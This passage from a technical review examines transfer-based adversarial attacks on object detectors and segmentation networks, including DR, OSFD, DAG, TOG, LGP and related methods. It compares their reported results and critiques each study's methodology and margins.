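Lu and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers as surrogates: VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152. They tested the perturbed images on five detectors: YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. The paper also lists three segmentation networks as targets, DeepLabv3+, DeepLabv3 and FCN, but its result tables omit DeepLabv3+. The perturbation budget was 16. The test images were 1,000 each from the COCO and VOC validation sets.

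The next table gives COCO scores for adversarial images generated on VGG-16, with 100 steps per attack. The scores are mAP for the five detectors and mIoU for DeepLabv3 and FCN.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DeepLabv3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 19.0 | 5.8 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
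| DIM | 20.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| TI-DIM | 19.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
| DR | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 12.9 |

DR does best on every target here except YOLOv3. Overall, it gives the lowest mAP in 25 of the 30 combinations of surrogate, detector and dataset, and the other five are all on YOLOv3. On segmentation, Lu and colleagues count 11 wins out of 12, but their table shows 10. Against DeepLabv3 on VOC, DR loses slightly to MI-FGSM when the surrogate is VGG-16 and to TI-DIM when it is ResNet-152.

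Some of DR's wins are also narrow. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, DR leaves Faster R-CNN at 14.3 on VOC, compared with 14.6 for TI-DIM. The table has no error margins, so it is unclear whether this difference is meaningful.

ImageNet validation images have no pixel labels and no full set of boxes, so for 5,000 of them Lu and colleagues used each target's predictions on the clean image as ground truth. The clean score is therefore 100 by definition, which gives these results the reference point that the COCO and VOC tables lack. DR reduced the average score to 7.4 for detectors and 16.9 for segmentation networks, even with the worst-transferring surrogate, Inception-v3, included in the averages. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Faster R-CNN scored only 1.3. These results still lack a random-noise control, but noise would have to be extremely destructive to cause a drop that large.

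Lu and colleagues also compared 20, 100 and 500 steps on COCO. Unlike earlier transfer studies on classifiers, they saw no overfitting to the surrogate as the number of steps grew. DR with 20 steps did more damage than any baseline with 500, so its advantage doesn't come from running longer. But this comparison covered only RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and two versions of SSD, and did not include YOLOv3, where DR usually loses.

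### How large the advantage is

Lu and colleagues report that DR lowers average mAP on COCO and VOC to 12.8, compared with 16.7 for TI-DIM, the best baseline. DR's average covers 30 results, all from 100-step runs, while TI-DIM's covers 60, half of them from its default 20-step runs. TI-DIM averages 18.7 with 20 steps and 14.7 with 100. When both attacks use 100 steps, the gap shrinks from 3.9 points to 1.9, and DR's mAP is 13% lower than TI-DIM's instead of 23%.

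The table gives the averages recomputed from only the 100-step runs. Each of the three surrogate columns shows the mean mAP over all detectors and both datasets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | Mean mAP, all surrogates | Mean mIoU, all surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 13.5 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 27.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 11.8 | 26.0 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 26.2 |
| DIM | 11.9 | 23.0 | 14.9 | 16.6 | 23.3 |
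| TI-DIM | 11.9 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 14.7 | 23.9 |
| DR | 9.8 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 12.8 | 20.0 |

The published margin for segmentation has the same flaw. Lu and colleagues compare DR's 20.0 mIoU with 25.9 for DIM, but DIM's score drops to 23.3 with 100 steps, and DR's is 14% lower than that. On ImageNet, using equal steps cuts DR's advantage in detection from 34% to 22%, and DIM narrowly replaces TI-DIM as the best baseline.

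At least one baseline entry also looks wrong. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Mask R-CNN's reported score on VOC under DIM rises from 27.7 after 20 steps to 44.6 after 100, while every other detector scored lower with more steps. If the true value at 100 steps were about 20, DIM's mean mAP would be 15.7 instead of 16.6, and TI-DIM would still be the best baseline.

In the paper's list of contributions, Lu and colleagues make a much larger claim of 52% lower mAP and 31% lower mIoU than the best baseline. They kept both figures in the version published at CVPR 2020, though its abstract says only that DR wins "by a large margin". No average in their tables supports the 52%, although two comparisons come close. DR's mean is 51% below the published mean of PGD, but PGD is the weakest baseline. On ImageNet, the published mean of TI-DIM is 51% above DR's, but that makes DR's only 34% lower.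 Some individual results do reach the claimed size. For example, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, DR reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO to 2.3, which is 54% below the best baseline's 5.0.

The results behind this average also differ widely between detectors. On YOLOv3, DR leaves a mean mAP of 32.3, which is worse for the attacker than TI-DIM's 30.2. On the other four detectors, DR leaves a mean of 7.9, 27% lower than TI-DIM's 10.8. An attacker who doesn't know the target's design therefore can't count on DR being the better attack.

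The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack, as in the segmentation tests by He and colleagues. Plain PGD on VGG-16 lowers the mean to 13.5, while DR on Inception-v3 lowers it only to 17.5.

### Attacking the features of a detector

DR uses a classifier as its surrogate. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead attack the backbone of a detector. They argue that detectors differ most in the parts after the backbone, so an attack on a detector's final output overfits to those parts. The backbones are more alike, and their feature maps have high values where the objects are. Their attack, OSFD, tries to lower these values and raise the ones just around the objects.

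OSFD maximises the squared distance between two sets of features, summed over the stages of the backbone:

L = Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σⱼ ( Fᵢⱼ(T(x′)) − k · Fᵢⱼ(x) )²

Here, Fᵢⱼ is the j-th of Nᵢ feature values at stage i, x is the clean image and x′ the perturbed one. T slightly rotates or resizes x′, and k, which the authors set to 3, multiplies the clean features. Setting k = 1 gives the loss of NRDM, an older attack that simply pushes the features away from their clean values.

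A row of six cells shows what k and T do. Suppose an object covers the middle of the row and T shifts it one cell to the right. At the start of the attack the perturbation is negligible, so the shifted features are the clean features moved by one cell. Maximising the loss lowers a feature where the difference is negative and raises it where the difference is positive.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
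|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean features | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Shifted features | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Difference with k = 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Difference with k = 3 | 0 | −3 | −11 | −8 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 3, the attack strongly lowers the features at the object's core and raises those in the cells at its right edge. With k = 1, it doesn't act on cell 4, although the object is still present there. If T did nothing, k = 3 would lower every non-zero feature and raise none. The transformations must be small, because a larger shift would move the object's peak into cells where the clean features are low, and the attack would then strengthen it.

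Ding and colleagues therefore limit rotation to 7 degrees and enlargement to a factor of 1.1. The rotation centre lies near the middle of the image or of an object's box, and the enlargement depends on the object's height and width. Any object taller than one eighth of the image allows the full vertical factor of 1.1. The loss therefore needs no labels, but the transformations use the positions and sizes of the boxes. Ding and colleagues describe a third transformation as Gaussian blur, but they give it a mean of 0 and elsewhere refer to Gaussian noise, so it is unclear which one the attack applies.

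The experiment used 2,000 VOC images of 800 by 800 pixels, a budget of 5 and 200 steps. It tested perturbations computed on one detector on seven others, whose clean mAP averaged between 62% and 64%. The table gives the mean mAP of those seven, in per cent, for each surrogate. VFNet is a one-stage detector without anchors. TOG attacks a detector's training loss, while FDA, NAA and RPA are feature attacks first developed for classifiers. All attacks use momentum, and all except the version of OSFD in the last row use DIM's random resizing.

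| Attack | YOLOv3 | VFNet | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 37.3 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
| NRDM | 27.2 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| FDA | 32.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 43.7 |
| NAA | 31.6 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| RPA | 29.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| OSFD with DIM | 15.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| OSFD with its own transformations | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

OSFD gives the lowest mean with every surrogate, and the choice of k seems to explain much of this. NRDM and OSFD with DIM differ mainly in k, and going from k = 1 to k = 3 lowers the mean by 3.8 to 12.2 points. The custom transformations lower it by another 0.9 to 3.2 points.

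The results are less clear on whether attacking features is better in general than attacking the output. Ding and colleagues conclude that it is, because TOG mostly transfers worse than NRDM. TOG does transfer worse with YOLOv3 and VFNet as surrogates, but the two tie with Mask R-CNN, and TOG transfers better with Faster R-CNN. FDA does well with two surrogates and fails with Mask R-CNN, which has a Swin transformer as its backbone here. The success of a feature attack can evidently depend on a particular backbone's feature values. For example, FDA separates high values from low ones by comparing them with the mean across channels, which Ding and colleagues suggest works poorly on YOLOv3 because its features can be negative.

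Ding and colleagues also removed the transformations one at a time, with Faster R-CNN as the surrogate. The targets' mean mAP rose from 3.9% to 4.8% without resizing, 6.2% without rotation and 4.6% without the blur. Without any of them it rose to 19.5%, a weaker attack than TOG, though TOG was combined with DIM. The loss thus depends heavily on some transformation of the image. They attribute this to the raised features around the object, and the example above shows how that could work. But random transformations also improve attacks whose loss has no such effect, by reducing overfitting to the surrogate. Removing them takes away both benefits, so the test doesn't show how much each contributes.

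The paper's perturbed images show some of the intended effect. On the surrogate, a large object's box often breaks up into several smaller ones, and a small object loses its box while false boxes appear around it. Other detectors also miss the original object, but they don't always produce the false boxes.

Ding and colleagues did not test DR, and the two setups differ too much for their results to be compared. DR's perturbations were generated on classifiers, with a budget of 16 and images of 224 or 299 pixels a side. OSFD degraded its targets with less than a third of that budget, but its surrogate was a detector, and many of the targets shared a backbone family with it. The 2026 paper *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* calls OSFD's results remarkable but objects that its use of internal features makes it more complicated to implement.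 The paper also notes that most transformation attacks on classifiers rely on much larger changes to the image than OSFD permits.

### Giving each feature a weight

DR and OSFD treat features according to their size. Another group of attacks first estimates how much each feature supports the correct class, and then concentrates on the important ones. FIA, an early member of this group, makes several copies of the image with random pixels masked and computes the gradient of the surrogate's output with respect to the features of one layer. The average gradient Δ serves as a set of weights. Averaging over altered copies is meant to remove gradients that depend on incidental details. The attack then changes the image to lower the weighted sum

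L = Σ Δᵢ · fᵢ(x′)

where fᵢ is the i-th feature of the perturbed image. RPA varies the size of the masked patches, and NAA estimates the importance of each feature by a different method.

Luo, Ge and Wang (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, changed how the copies are made. They argue that masking mostly disturbs the coarse content of an image, whereas convolutional networks also rely on fine detail such as texture. To make each copy, their attack, SAFER, divides the image into 25 blocks and gives each block a 10% chance of being replaced by one from an image of another class. It then converts the result into a frequency spectrum, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones, adds a rotated and weakened version of the spectrum to the original spectrum, and converts the sum back into an image. SAFER averages the gradients of 30 such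 copies.

The printed algorithm computes Δ from the loss and then lowers the weighted sum. Taken literally, that would lower the loss and help the classifier. The method makes sense if Δ is the gradient of the correct class's score, and the results suggest that the experiments used the correct sign.

Luo and colleagues tested SAFER on 1,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for perturbations made on Inception-v3. Inception-v4, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 are convolutional networks, DeiT-B and Swin-T are vision transformers, and the last column is for an Inception-v3 trained partly on perturbed images from other models.

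| Attack | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | DeiT-B | Swin-T | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 42.4 | 33.0 | 39.6 | 13.0 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| FIA | 83.3 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 34.6 | 50.9 | 43.3 |
| RPA | 84.1 | 77.7 | 75.7 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 44.8 |
| NAA | 82.9 | 74.7 | 70.1 | 39.4 | 54.3 | 49.9 |
| SAFER | 87.2 | 78.6 | 78.2 | 43.8 | 59.0 | 50.5 |

On the convolutional networks, FIA roughly doubles MI-FGSM's success rate, while SAFER beats the best earlier feature attack by only 0.6 to 4.7 points. The feature attacks also compute more gradients. SAFER computes 30 for the weights before its ten steps, so in total it computes about four times as many as MI-FGSM with the same number of steps. FIA, RPA and NAA also averaged over 30 copies, so this doesn't affect SAFER's comparison with them.

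Some defences reduced these rates greatly, and others only slightly. SAFER still succeeded on 76.4% of the images against JPEG compression, but on only 6.8% against NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations.

A middle layer worked best, as in DR's layer study. Success rose with depth at first, then fell sharply in the later layers. In Inception-v3, Luo and colleagues chose a layer in the same group of blocks as Lu and colleagues did, even though the two attacks have different losses and the experiments covered different tasks. This agreement makes it more plausible that middle layers are a good choice for feature attacks in general.

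SAFER was tested only on classifiers, and the ranking of attacks may well be different for detectors. Ding and colleagues ran its closest predecessors, NAA and RPA, on detectors. Both transferred worse than NRDM, which does not weight features, when the surrogate was YOLOv3, and worse than FDA when it was VFNet or Faster R-CNN. A gain of a few points over NAA and RPA on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that SAFER would improve attacks on detectors.

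## Attacks built from a detector's own losses

DR and OSFD, the feature attacks tested on detectors, do not use the boxes and labels that a detector outputs. The older approach attacks those outputs directly, using the detector's training losses or close variants of them. The attacks in this section date from 2017 to 2024, and the newest detector they target is YOLOv8. None of the tests includes a later YOLO version or RT-DETR, a faster relative of DETR, so the scores may not carry over to those detectors.

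### Which outputs an attack can use

Lowering the objectness scores makes a detector discard real objects as background, and raising them at empty positions produces false detections. An attack on the box coordinates can move or resize the box until its IoU with the true box is too low to count as a match, even if the label stays correct. An attack on the class scores can change the label without moving the box. In a two-stage detector, the attacker can also attack the region proposals, because the second stage never classifies an object that no proposal covers.

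TOG, the attack that Chow and colleagues developed, can use all three loss terms. It applies PGD to the detector's training loss. To make objects vanish, it lowers the objectness loss for an image labelled as empty, written ∅:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − α · sign(∇L_obj(xₜ, ∅)))

TOG makes a detector fabricate objects by changing the minus sign in the update for its object-vanishing attack to a plus. To mislabel objects, it keeps the true boxes, replaces their labels with chosen wrong labels and lowers the full loss. The untargeted version raises the full loss for the true boxes and labels. TOG works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors because it doesn't need region proposals.

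### DAG step by step

DAG, from Xie and colleagues, attacks only the class scores. In a two-stage detector it treats each region proposal as a separate classification problem:

1. Loosen non-maximum suppression in the proposal stage, so that it removes a proposal only if it overlaps a better one by more than 0.9 instead of the usual 0.7. This raises the number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000.
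2. Keep the proposals that have an IoU above 0.1 with a true object and a score above 0.1 for that object's class.
3. Draw a random reassignment of the classes for this image, in which no class keeps its own label. If it turns "dog" into "sofa", every dog proposal in the image gets "sofa" as its wrong label.
4. Find the proposals that the network still classifies correctly, and add up the gradients of their losses.
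5. Scale the result so that its largest entry is 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, and change the image by that amount in the direction that lowers the loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until no proposal keeps its correct class, or for at most 150 steps.

The loss sums the gap between the right and the wrong class over the remaining proposals:

L = Σ [ f_right(x′, tₙ) − f_wrong(x′, tₙ) ]

Here tₙ is a proposal, and f is the network's class score before it becomes a probability. Suppose a dog proposal is randomly assigned the label "sofa" and starts with scores of 6 for "dog" and 2.5 for "sofa", which adds 3.5 to the loss. After some steps, "dog" has fallen to 4.1, "sofa" has risen to 3.9, and "cat" is at 4.2. The proposal then drops out of the sum because its top class is now "cat". It doesn't have to be classified as "sofa", because the random label only gives the attack a direction.

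Step 1 uses dense proposals because the detector produces new proposals when the image is perturbed. If the attack has fooled thousands of boxes, any new box probably lies within a few pixels of one of them. Xie and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger as they kept more proposals.

DAG sets no perturbation budget, but its perturbations stay small because each step is small and the attack stops early. Stopping early also leaves many proposals only just misclassified, which may hurt transfer, as with SegPGD.

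### DAG's original transfer tests

The original tests used Faster R-CNN surrogates with two backbones, VGG-16 and the smaller ZFNet. The table shows mAP (%) on the VOC 2007 test set. R-FCN is another two-stage detector. The labels "07" and "07+12" are the years of the training images.

| Perturbation from | ZFNet, 07 | ZFNet, 07+12 | VGG-16, 07 | VGG-16, 07+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
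| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 |
| ZFNet, 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 |
| VGG-16, 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 |
| Sum of ZFNet and VGG-16, both 07+12 | 13.15 | 2.13 | 28.92 | 4.28 | 63.93 |

Perturbations transfer well to a network with the same design but different training images, and hardly at all to one with a different backbone. Adding two perturbations together works better on R-FCN than using either alone. The summed perturbation is larger than either one, but its size doesn't explain the gain, because R-FCN still scored 76.23% when Xie and colleagues shuffled the summed perturbation.

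In segmentation, too, the attack transferred better between networks with the same backbone. DAG targets every pixel in this task and may take up to 200 steps. A perturbation from an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone cut the mIoU of a DeepLab network with the same backbone from 70.72% to 45.16%, but it cut the mIoU of a DeepLab network with a ResNet-101 backbone only from 76.11% to 73.98%.

Sharing a backbone seemed to matter more for transfer than sharing a task. Perturbations from the VGG-16 FCN lowered the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN's mAP from 68.88% to 56.33%, while perturbations from the ZFNet Faster R-CNN lowered it only to 66.63% on the same images. Perturbations from the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN also lowered the FCN's mIoU from 54.87% to 43.06%.

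### DAG, RAP, UEA and TOG on the same detector

The 2020 study by Chow and colleagues ran four untargeted attacks on one Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone. RAP attacks the proposal stage. It lowers

Σ [ log Cⱼ + ‖bⱼ − τ‖² ]

where Cⱼ is the objectness of proposal j, bⱼ the four numbers that fit its box to the object, and τ a set of large false values for them. The first term removes proposals, and the second spoils the boxes of those that remain.

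UEA trains a generator network to produce the perturbations. The generator learns both to lower DAG's loss and to make the backbone's feature maps resemble fixed random ones, mainly where the proposals are, so UEA is partly a feature attack. Once trained, the generator needs no gradients from the detector.

The next table compares the perturbation size and running time of the four attacks. The paper gives the size of each perturbation as a Euclidean distance divided by the number of pixels. The third column converts this to a root-mean-square change per pixel value, assuming images of 600 by 600 pixels. The time includes running the detector.

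| Attack | Largest change, out of 255 | Root-mean-square change | Structural similarity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAG | 6 | 0.2 | 0.999 | 7.99 |
| RAP | 21 | 0.9 | 0.994 | 4.04 |
| TOG | 8 | 5 | 0.862 | 1.68 |
| UEA | 87 | 17 | 0.652 | 0.17 |

UEA generates its images at 300 by 300 pixels. If Chow and colleagues measured its distortion at that size, the root-mean-square change is about 8 instead of 17. Its largest change would still be more than five times a budget of 16, and its similarity score is by far the lowest.

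The mAP scores on VOC, in per cent, show how far each attack transferred:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3, Darknet53 | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.37 | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 81.21 | 70.37 | 75.15 | 78.38 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 81.80 | 69.45 | 75.77 | 76.84 |
| TOG | 2.64 | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 51.92 | 31.88 | 47.08 | 47.66 |

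UEA is the weakest attack on the surrogate and the only one that transfers. Chow and colleagues attribute the transfer to UEA's high distortion, and the results fit that explanation. Both SSD networks use VGG-16, like the surrogate, but they lost 38% and 40% of their mAP, about as much as YOLOv3 with Darknet53 (38%) and less than YOLOv3 with MobileNet (56%). If UEA worked by corrupting VGG-16 features, it should have hurt the SSD networks most.

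But distortion can't fully explain these results. TOG's root-mean-square change is more than 20 times DAG's, yet it lowers the four targets' scores by only 2.3 points on average, compared with 1.5 for DAG. The surrogate matters too. With SSD512 as the surrogate and the same cap of 8, TOG cut the score of YOLOv3 with Darknet53 to 56.21%, not far from UEA's 51.92%, and that of Faster R-CNN to 35.98%. UEA's generator also learns from many images, which might make its perturbations less specific to one network's gradients. Scaling UEA's perturbations down to a cap of 8, or shuffling them, would help separate these explanations, but the study did neither.

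TOG's poor transfer from Faster R-CNN also depends on the test setup. The attack transferred far better from that detector in the OSFD tests, where Ding and colleagues added momentum and random resizing and used mostly newer backbones.

### Detectors without anchors

DAG, RAP and UEA all depend on region proposals, which anchor-free detectors such as CenterNet lack. CenterNet outputs a heatmap for each class and treats each peak as the centre of an object. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Category-wise Attack*, first tried to misclassify only the peaks, but the detector still found the objects. Sometimes a neighbouring pixel became the new peak and gave almost the same box, and sometimes new peaks appeared on the upper and lower halves of a person.

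The attack therefore targets every heatmap pixel with a score above 0.1, including pixels that could become peaks later. The dense version computes one gradient per class, from the summed classification loss of all that class's target pixels. It scales the gradients to the same maximum, adds them and takes a step in the direction of the sum's sign. A class with one object thus gets as much weight as a class with twenty. The sparse version tries to change as few pixels as possible, and alters less than 1% of them.

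Liao and colleagues saved all perturbed images as JPEG files before testing them. The table gives mAP on VOC as a percentage. The category-wise attacks used a CenterNet with a DLA34 backbone as the surrogate, and DAG used the Faster R-CNN.

| Attack | CenterNet, DLA34 | CenterNet, ResNet-18 | CenterNet, ResNet-101 | Faster R-CNN | SSD300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 67 | 76 | 71 | 77 |
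| DAG | 75 | 65 | 74 | 60 | 76 |
| Category-wise, dense | 7 | 50 | 62 | 53 | 67 |
| Category-wise, sparse | 41 | 42 | 53 | 44 | 62 |

Both versions beat DAG on every target, but DAG hardly worked here. It left even its own surrogate at 60%, compared with 5% in the paper's white-box results. JPEG compression had evidently removed most of DAG's perturbation, which is plausible because its average change is smaller than the gap between adjacent pixel values. The comparison therefore tests how well perturbations survive compression as much as how well they transfer. The dense perturbations were also nearly twice as large as DAG's by root-mean-square size. For the sparse ones, the paper reports how many pixels changed but not the average size of the change.

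The paper's transfer ratio divides the relative loss of mAP on the target by the loss on the surrogate. This makes results harder to interpret, because the ratio is inflated when an attack fails on its own surrogate. DAG gets a ratio of 0.16 for lowering DLA34's mAP by 2 points, while the dense attack from a ResNet-18 surrogate gets 0.17 for lowering ResNet-101's mAP by 11 points.

Attacks transferred better from the more accurate surrogate. On COCO, dense perturbations from the ResNet-18 CenterNet left CornerNet, another anchor-free detector, at 38%, while those from the DLA34 version cut it to 13%. Liao and colleagues suggest that better detectors have heatmaps more tightly focused on the objects, but they show this for only one image.

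### One attack for every detector

Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, wanted an attack that needs no changes for a new type of detector. Their method, LGP, uses only the boxes and scores that the detector outputs before any duplicates are removed. For each true object, it picks the five boxes with the highest IoU and the five with the highest class scores. These boxes shift as the image changes, so at every step LGP finds the current boxes that match them best. It then lowers the sum of three losses:

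- The shape loss pulls each box's width and height towards a tenth of their values (on COCO).
- The location loss reduces the box's IoU with the true one and pushes their centres apart.
- The class loss raises the score for background.

A further term penalises large changes to the image, most heavily outside the objects. LGP has no fixed perturbation budget.

Attacking several outputs at once made LGP stronger on the surrogate. With the class loss alone, LGP cut a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 51.0% to 10.2%. Adding the shape loss brought it to 4.4%, and adding the location loss brought it to 2.4%. The shape loss nearly doubled the distortion on a standard index of image quality, so part of its gain may come from larger changes to the image. The location loss barely changed that index.

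To test transfer, Li and colleagues used Faster R-CNN as the surrogate and adjusted the attacks to give similar image quality, about 40 decibels on a version of the signal-to-noise ratio. The next table gives the mAP of four newer detectors, in per cent. X101 is ResNeXt-101, a variant of ResNet.

| Attack | ATSS, ResNet-101 | FCOS, X101 | GFL, X101 | DetectoRS, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
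| DAG | 11.8 | 10.6 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| TOG | 20.0 | 27.5 | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| LGP | 10.1 | 10.9 | 34.2 | 30.5 |
| LGP, three backbones combined | 3.8 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.5 |

With a single backbone, LGP transfers less well than DAG to three of the four targets, even though DAG is six years older and attacks only class scores. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because DAG accepts any wrong class, whereas LGP pushes every box towards background.

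DAG also does far better here than in the 2020 study, where it lowered no other detector's score by more than 2.3 points. One likely reason is that its changes to the image can be larger here. A signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels allows a root-mean-square change of up to about 2.5, more than ten times DAG's 0.2 in the 2020 study. But the detectors and their backbones also differ, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of larger changes.

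The best results come from adding together the perturbations that LGP computes on three versions of Faster R-CNN, with ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101 backbones. This combination beat GARSDC on all four detectors, even though GARSDC queries the target. The gain is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues don't separately report the distortion of the combined perturbation, which is probably larger than that of its parts. Every target in the table also has one of these three backbones, so the result doesn't show how well the combination would work on other backbones.

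LGP perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN also transferred to Deformable DETR, a transformer-based successor to DETR, lowering its score from 60.7% to 25.8%. They lowered the score of TOOD, a one-stage detector, from 51.8% to 13.7%.

### The distortion-aware attack on YOLOv8

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong et al., 2024) also uses the full training loss, but changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the surrogate currently detects. Each step adds the gradient itself instead of its sign, so pixels with larger gradients change more. The attack stops when no boxes remain, when it reaches a chosen success rate, or when the image has changed by a chosen amount, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the original and perturbed pixel values.

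The table gives some of their mAP results on COCO, in per cent. YOLOv8n is the smallest version of YOLOv8 and YOLOv8x is the largest. Swin-T is a detector with a transformer backbone.

| Perturbation from | YOLOv8n | YOLOv8x | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.04 | 40.02 | 27.90 | 22.90 | 32.47 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.06 | 29.52 | 13.57 | 10.69 | 17.22 |
| YOLOv8x | 1.42 | 0.05 | 5.32 | 3.58 | 8.57 |
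| Faster R-CNN | 3.86 | 13.96 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 12.70 |

Pham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce perturbations that generalise better. But larger models were also harder to fool, so the attack changed their images more. In the only example with published figures, the correlation between the attacked image and the original was 0.9996 for YOLOv8n and 0.9436 for YOLOv8x. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the original image, a correlation of 0.9436 means its standard deviation is about 35% of the image's. If the image's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, the root-mean-square change would be about 21, larger than any in the 2020 study. YOLOv8x may therefore be the best surrogate here mostly because its perturbations are the largest.

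The paper's headline comparison with DAG has the same problem and several others. It reports a success rate, measured as the relative loss of mAP, of 80.44% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 16.23% for DAG. According to the text, the test used VOC images, but the 80.44% is calculated from COCO scores. DAG's figure comes from a different experiment, reported in the original DAG paper.

| | Distortion-aware attack | DAG |
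|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | YOLOv8x | Two Faster R-CNNs, perturbations added |
| Target | Faster R-CNN | R-FCN |
| Test images | COCO 2017 | VOC 2007 |
| mAP before and after | 27.20 to 5.32 | 76.40 to 63.93 |
| Relative loss | 80.44% | 16.32% (16.23% in the text) |
| Distortion in this test | Not reported | Not reported for the sum |

Even the clean score of 27.20 differs from the 27.90 in the paper's main COCO results. The actual VOC results look stronger still, with Faster R-CNN falling from 46.13% to 0.41%, but they are odd. Perturbations from YOLOv8n left YOLOv8x at 29.52% on COCO but cut its score from 64.00% to 1.25% on VOC. The networks were the same, and perturbations from Faster R-CNN showed no such jump in effect between the datasets. Much larger distortion of the VOC images could explain the jump, but the paper doesn't report how much those images changed.

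The comparison did not match the two attacks' distortion, so it is weak evidence about which one transfers better. DAG can also do better than its 16% here. In tests by Li and colleagues, which used a different surrogate and probably larger perturbations, DAG reduced the mAP of ATSS by 78% and that of FCOS by 80%.

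## Attacks built from segmentation networks

Early studies disagree about whether perturbations transfer between segmentation networks. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports that transfer "rarely appears" in this task. *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that it can be easy to achieve. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attacks' goals and in how each group measured success.

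### Two tests of transfer

Xiao and colleagues trained DRN-D-22, a residual network with atrous convolution, three times on Cityscapes from different starting weights. They used one copy as the surrogate for two targeted attacks, DAG and Houdini. Houdini's loss combines the gap between class scores with the task's own measure of error. Both attacks tried to make the network label a street scene so that the label map showed the cartoon cat Hello Kitty. At least 96% of the pixels took the chosen label on the surrogate, but the cat was mostly absent from the label maps of the other two copies.

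The score measured only how well the output matched the cat, and it left out the 13 classes with the lowest IoU. If a perturbation makes another network label the road as a building, this counts as a failure unless the cat has a building there. The result therefore doesn't show how much ordinary accuracy the other copies lost.

As a control, Xiao and colleagues trained classifiers with the same designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of tiny images with ten classes each. Targeted perturbations did transfer between these classifiers, so they conclude that segmentation itself is the obstacle. But besides changing the task, the control made the goal much easier, because an attack on a classifier needs only one wrong label out of ten, while producing the cat in a full Cityscapes image requires about two million correct pixel labels.

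Gu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks with a perturbation budget of about 8 and measured the drop in mIoU, so any error counted. Even the plain iterative attack transferred under this test. Perturbations from an FCN with a VGG-16 backbone cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 backbone from 78.17% to 31.95% on VOC.

Copies of one design should be the easiest targets, so differences between surrogate and target can't explain the 2018 failure, but the number of steps might. Gu and colleagues found that perturbations from the FCN kept transferring well even after 10,000 steps, while those from a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone began to overfit after about five. They attribute the overfitting to the skip connections in residual networks, though they did not test this by removing them. DRN is also a residual network, and the attacks in the 2018 study took roughly 100 steps. However,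 DAG's steps are much smaller, so the two counts are not directly comparable.

Gu and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, so the earlier finding may still hold for those. Targeted attacks also transferred far less well than untargeted ones in the classifier benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where an attack needed to produce only one wrong label.

### Detecting an attack by comparing overlapping patches

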